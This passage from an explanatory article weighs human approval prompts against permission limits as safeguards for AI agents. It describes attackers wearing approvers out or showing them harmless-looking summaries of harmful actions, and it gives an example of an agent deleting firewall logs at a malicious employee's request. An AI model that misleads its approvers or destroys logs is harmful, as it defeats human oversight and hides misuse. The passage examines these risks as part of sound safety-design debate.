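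Mitchell and colleagues also describe a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the error by checking other warning systems. This is a good argument for keeping people in control, but those people were trained for the job and had independent information. A clerk who sees only the prompt "Approve refund?" is much less likely to catch an error.

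Companies that build agents argue nearly the opposite, that a human approver isn't always the best safeguard. In responses to a US government consultation on agent security, Anthropic and Perplexity warned that people who see too many prompts approve them without scrutiny. Microsoft argued that people should review only high-impact or uncertain actions. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit approvers by wearing them out with requests or showing them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action, and an approval obtained this way makes the attack look legitimate.

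Another of the cyber-security agencies' examples supports the companies' argument. A malicious employee asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. A busy approver might mistake the request for routine maintenance. If the agent had no permission to change logs, the deletion would fail no matter who asked or who was on duty.

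These companies benefit from fewer prompts, since interruptions make their products less useful. But Anthropic's experiment and the surveys of developers give reason to doubt that a tired approver adds much protection. The companies' argument is weaker when no rule can describe the harm in advance. A permission can limit how many customers receive an email, but it can't check whether a notice recalling a dangerous kettle names the right model. Under Microsoft's approach, a person would review that email because of its high impact, and Mitchell and colleagues would also want a person to be able to stop it.

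They are more likely to disagree about an agent that has sent such notices correctly for two years. Under the principle that autonomy is earned, the company could stop requiring approval. Mitchell and colleagues could accept that too, as long as people still set the agent's limits and could stop it, but they would not remove those controls however long the agent's record was.
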